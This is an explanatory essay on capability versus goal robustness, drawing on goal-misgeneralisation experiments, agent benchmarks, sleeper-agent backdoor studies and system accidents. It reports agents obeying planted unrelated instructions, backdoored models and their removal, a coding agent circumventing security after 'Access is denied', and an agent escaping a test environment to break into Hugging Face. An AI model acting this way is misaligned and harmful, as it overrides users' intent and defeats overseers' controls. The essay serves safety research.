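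Robustness scores usually measure how far performance falls in new conditions. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, suggests using two axes instead, one for whether a system's capabilities carry over and one for whether its goal does. A system that breaks and one that skilfully does the wrong thing might get the same low score, but the first has failed on capabilities and the second on its goal.

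*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the second kind of failure. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right end of the level. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dealt with the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

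A raw success rate can hide this, because an agent that runs to the right will bump into many coins by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The standard agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested which wrong goal the agent had learned. When they made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so its goal was to move right rather than to reach the wall. But the part of the system that predicts future reward had learned to predict the most reward beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to its predictions.

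Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but somebody had to know that the coin's position was the thing to vary. Developers also can't count on the agent to signal that something is wrong. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help. Asking improved its results, but when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the requests came only after it had made mistakes. Its internal state didn't seem to represent the coin at all, so a coin in an unusual place didn't prompt it to ask for help.

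### Why competence can make things worse

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that shows both kinds of failure. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing some for each wrong one. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner.

| Conditions | What the agent did | Did its skills carry over? | Did the intended goal? |
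|---|---|---|---|
| Partner takes the right order | Followed it and scored well | Yes | Apparently |
| Agent's view flipped upside down | Got stuck near the top of the map | No | Impossible to tell |
| Partner takes a wrong order | Followed it and kept losing reward | Yes | No |

An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1. The agent that followed the wrong partner ended far below zero because it was skilled enough to get round the obstacles and reach many wrong spheres. It also received its past reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to change its behaviour.

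A simple model shows when extra competence stops being an advantage. Let c be the chance that an agent achieves whatever it pursues, and q the chance that new conditions lead it to pursue the wrong goal. Achieving the right goal is worth 1, achieving the wrong one costs H, and achieving nothing is worth 0. Then

expected value = c × [(1 − q) − q × H]

If H is 9, the part in square brackets is positive when q is below 10% and negative when it is above. If q is 5%, raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the expected value from 0.25 to 0.45. If q is 20%, the same improvement lowers it from −0.5 to −0.9. This is why Mikulik concludes that more robust capabilities are good only if the goal is equally robust, and that people might prefer some systems to be totally confused.

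The model understates the danger of incompetence, since a self-driving car that gets confused on a freeway can kill someone. But a capable system can seek out bad outcomes that a confused one would almost never cause by accident. Mikulik adds that a capable system might also hinder attempts to shut it down.

The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. Readers commenting on *2-D Robustness* pointed out that any clumsy behaviour can be redescribed as skilful pursuit of a strange goal. Shah and colleagues offer a provisional test. If a little extra training or a better prompt quickly gets a model to do the intended task in the new setting, the model already had the capability, and the failure was in its goal. This test makes the distinction usable in practice, but it doesn't yet provide a way to measure either axis.

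### Capability and alignment in current agents

These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how often it does, because game-playing agents are small and their designers often chose conditions that would expose the problem. Tests of language models now show similarly that an agent can be capable of a task and still not do what its user wants.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, started from 89 tasks for agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They removed a necessary detail from each instruction and put it somewhere the agent would naturally look, such as a comment in a program. Beside it they put an unrelated instruction, for example to create a marker file. A well-aligned agent should use the detail and leave the unrelated instruction alone. They scored this as

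task alignment = share of tasks solved after seeing the detail × share of unrelated instructions ignored

where the first share counts only tasks that the agent could solve with full instructions. The table shows four of the ten models, with results in per cent.

| Model | Solved with full instructions | Solved after seeing the detail | Unrelated instructions ignored | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
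| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 85 | 27 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 77 | 94 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 75 | 12 | 9 |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 31 | 72 | 52 | 37 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were almost equally capable, but GPT-5.5 carried out nearly three-quarters of the unrelated instructions it encountered, while Claude carried out only 6%. Qwen solved less than half as many tasks as GPT-5.5 but was better aligned. The agents usually finished the job and carried out the unrelated instructions too, so a test that checked only the finished job would have missed the problem.

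The unrelated instructions were harmless, and the study doesn't establish why the models followed them. Perhaps following every instruction worked well in training because irrelevant ones were rare. That would make this a case of goal misgeneralisation, but nobody has tested that explanation here. Newer models have since replaced most of the models in the study.

*AM-Bench* (2026) tested for more serious misbehaviour in 35 scenarios that varied the threat to an agent and its opportunity to act against its instructions. Average rates of misaligned behaviour among ten leading models ranged from close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial scenarios are a poor guide to rates in ordinary use, but differences this large between capable models make it hard to believe that alignment comes automatically with competence. An agent could pass every rewording and broken-tool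 test in Rabanser and colleagues' reliability study and still be badly misaligned.

### Unwanted behaviour can be robust too

The four-part definition of robustness doesn't require the stable property to be good. If the target is "leaks the user's files when a certain word appears" and the modifier is further safety training, developers can't use that training to fix a robust model.

Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the input, which security researchers call a backdoor. They then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, including training on attacks designed to provoke it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that the hidden behaviour survived every method, and that training on attacks taught the models to conceal it better. The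 same paper infers that deception that arose on its own would be even harder to remove, because nobody would know it was there.

That inference is less certain than it seems, because the experiment's result depends heavily on its details. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat it with two Llama models. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on the algorithm that adjusted its parameters and on whether the training examples included written-out reasoning. Some effects were reversed. Hubinger and colleagues had found that written-out reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but in the new experiments it seemed to make them less persistent. The researchers concluded that lasting backdoors may be harder to create than the 2024 paper suggests.

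More recent work has looked at what a defender can do without knowing the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model backdoors such as transferring money whenever a certain place name appeared. In their defence, the defender first trains a second backdoor with a known trigger into the model, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

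The first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments. Others survived in full or in part, and in some cases the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action instead. After the second step, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The first step erased only about 36% of backdoors that an attacker had planted together.

Later training can often remove planted behaviour, at least from a small model, but it may leave traces. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the trigger in one repaired model's internal activity, although the model now responded normally. Whether further training could revive the behaviour from such traces is an open question. A defender would also like to know whether a model has any planted behaviour to remove. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some methods can flag a poisoned model,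 but none reliably reveals what the hidden behaviour is.

In all these experiments, researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, so the results don't show whether a goal that a model picks up by accident during its main training would be easier or harder to remove. It may be easier because it has no secret trigger, or harder because it is tied to useful skills.

### Wrong instructions, harmful uses and bad combinations

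A model with no hidden behaviour and no misgeneralised goal can still do harm by carrying out a faulty specification. The CoinRun agent, an example of goal misgeneralisation, had a correct reward but learned something else, so it scored badly on that reward at test. A system with a faulty specification scores well on it while producing results nobody wanted, as when a model learns to exploit the judge that scores its answers.

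Most instructions leave things out. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) gave eight leading models either a full specification or a partial instruction, and their success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial one. The models often fixed the case the user had reported but not the rule that caused it. For example, a model might correct one customer's invoice but leave the wrong tax rate in place for everyone else. Four attempts with feedback on the consequences didn't close the gap. Success rates were 16 to 34 points higher when the models were told to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user wanted than when they followed it literally.

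Encouraging agents to fill in what is missing also carries a risk. Mavali and colleagues describe a case reported by OpenAI in which a coding agent met an "Access is denied" message. The agent inferred that security controls were blocking its progress and tried to get around them, when it should have looked for another way to do its task.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *What OpenAI's rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack*, reports that in July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models pursued a high result on a cybersecurity test so aggressively that it escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, rejected the idea that it had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." On that reading, the specification left out a limit that any human tester would have taken for granted.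 Persisting through obstacles is a kind of robustness, and more of it would only have made the agent more dangerous.

A sound specification doesn't help if the person who writes it means harm. If a government uses face recognition to track down peaceful protesters, every improvement in how the system copes with fog, poor cameras and partly covered faces makes it better at this. Resistance to jailbreaks can stop an outsider from misusing a model, but not an operator who controls the model and can remove its safeguards. The attackers in Huang and colleagues' study also control the model, since they build it for others to download. Their backdoors worked almost 100% of the time when the trigger was present and never without it, so the model performed very well by the attackers' specification.

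It can be hard to tell from an output which of these problems produced it. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed tips when a user asked how to steal from a shop. The model may have seen few harmful questions in training and so learned to be informative even when the answer could do harm, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so perhaps it learned exactly what they rewarded. The user also apparently wanted to steal, so misuse may have played a part. More varied training data would help if the cause was goal misgeneralisation, and better instructions to the raters would help if the model learned what they rewarded.

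Finally, components or decisions that are each reasonable can be dangerous together. Leveson's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. The ship was not on its usual route, and the port's ramp couldn't reach the upper car deck, so the crew had filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The crewman who should have closed the bow doors was asleep. To keep to the schedule, the first officer had followed common practice and gone back to the wheelhouse without waiting to see them closed. The captain couldn't see the doors from there and had no indicator light. Water came in and spread across the car deck, which had no dividing walls because they would have slowed loading.

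The sleeping crewman failed, but his failure alone does not explain the accident, because a sister ship had once made the same crossing safely with its bow doors open. The people who planned the ship, the port and the timetable each made sensible decisions with the information they had, but they did not know how those decisions would combine.

Agents that work alongside one another can have the same problem. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent cancels any order that nobody confirms within 24 hours, and its scheduling agent saves up confirmations and sends them every Monday. Each follows a sensible rule and would pass its own tests, but together they cancel most of the week's supply orders. Shah and colleagues describe a larger version of this risk. If many powerful systems depend on some condition that never varied in training, a change in that condition could make a few of them fail. Those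 failures would change conditions for the other systems and could cause more failures.

### Could a broader definition close the gap?

One could object that all these examples use too narrow a notion of robustness. If robustness means staying aligned with what people want under all conditions, the CoinRun agent and the backdoored models were never robust. Researchers sometimes use the word this way. Shah and colleagues class goal misgeneralisation as a kind of robustness failure, and Langosco and colleagues called it "objective robustness failure" in an earlier version of their paper.

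The broad definition has a practical advantage, because methods for handling worst cases can then help with goals as well. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a result of this kind. They define an agent's regret in a situation as

regret = best achievable score − agent's score

Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that training stops once an agent's average score is within 0.02 of the best possible. Suppose also that the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour in only 1% of training situations. Having the wrong goal then lowers an agent's average score by at most 0.01, so training may stop with that goal in place. If the two goals lead to different behaviour in 90% of situations in use, and the wrong one lowers the score by 0.5 each time, the average loss is 0.45.

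Minimax regret training instead judges an agent by its expected regret under the worst mix of situations. An agent that scores within 0.02 of the best possible under that mix will do so under every other mix of the same situations, so an agent with the wrong goal can't pass this test. In the researchers' experiments with simple grid mazes, existing methods based on this idea did better than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

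However, the proof holds only if training reliably rewards the true goal in the rare situations where the goals lead to different behavior. The method can keep an agent pursuing the intended goal in unfamiliar conditions, but someone still has to specify that goal and score the agent's behavior correctly in cases they may never have thought about.

The broad definition as a whole has the same limitation. If the stable property is "causes no unacceptable harm", the system includes everyone who uses it, and the range covers all the conditions it will meet, then robustness is sufficient for safety because the definition already includes safety. The difficult part is then deciding what should stay stable, and a robust accuracy score or a price per jailbreak is evidence only about a much smaller claim.

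That choice is hard even in simple cases. The lander's software was perfectly robust if the target was to shut down the engines when the legs sent a signal, but not at all robust if the target was to shut them down only after landing. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went for the gem. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether its designers wanted it to find lines or yellow things, and the training did not distinguish between the two.

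A system sometimes has to change its behaviour to keep serving the same goal. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's meetings with friends, nearly always in restaurants. When the pandemic comes, she wants video calls. An assistant that keeps booking restaurants has stable behaviour, but it would have to switch to video calls to keep serving her wishes. If she then asks for a dinner that would put an elderly guest at risk, her wishes may no longer be the right target either, and testing for stability cannot establish whose interests should replace them.
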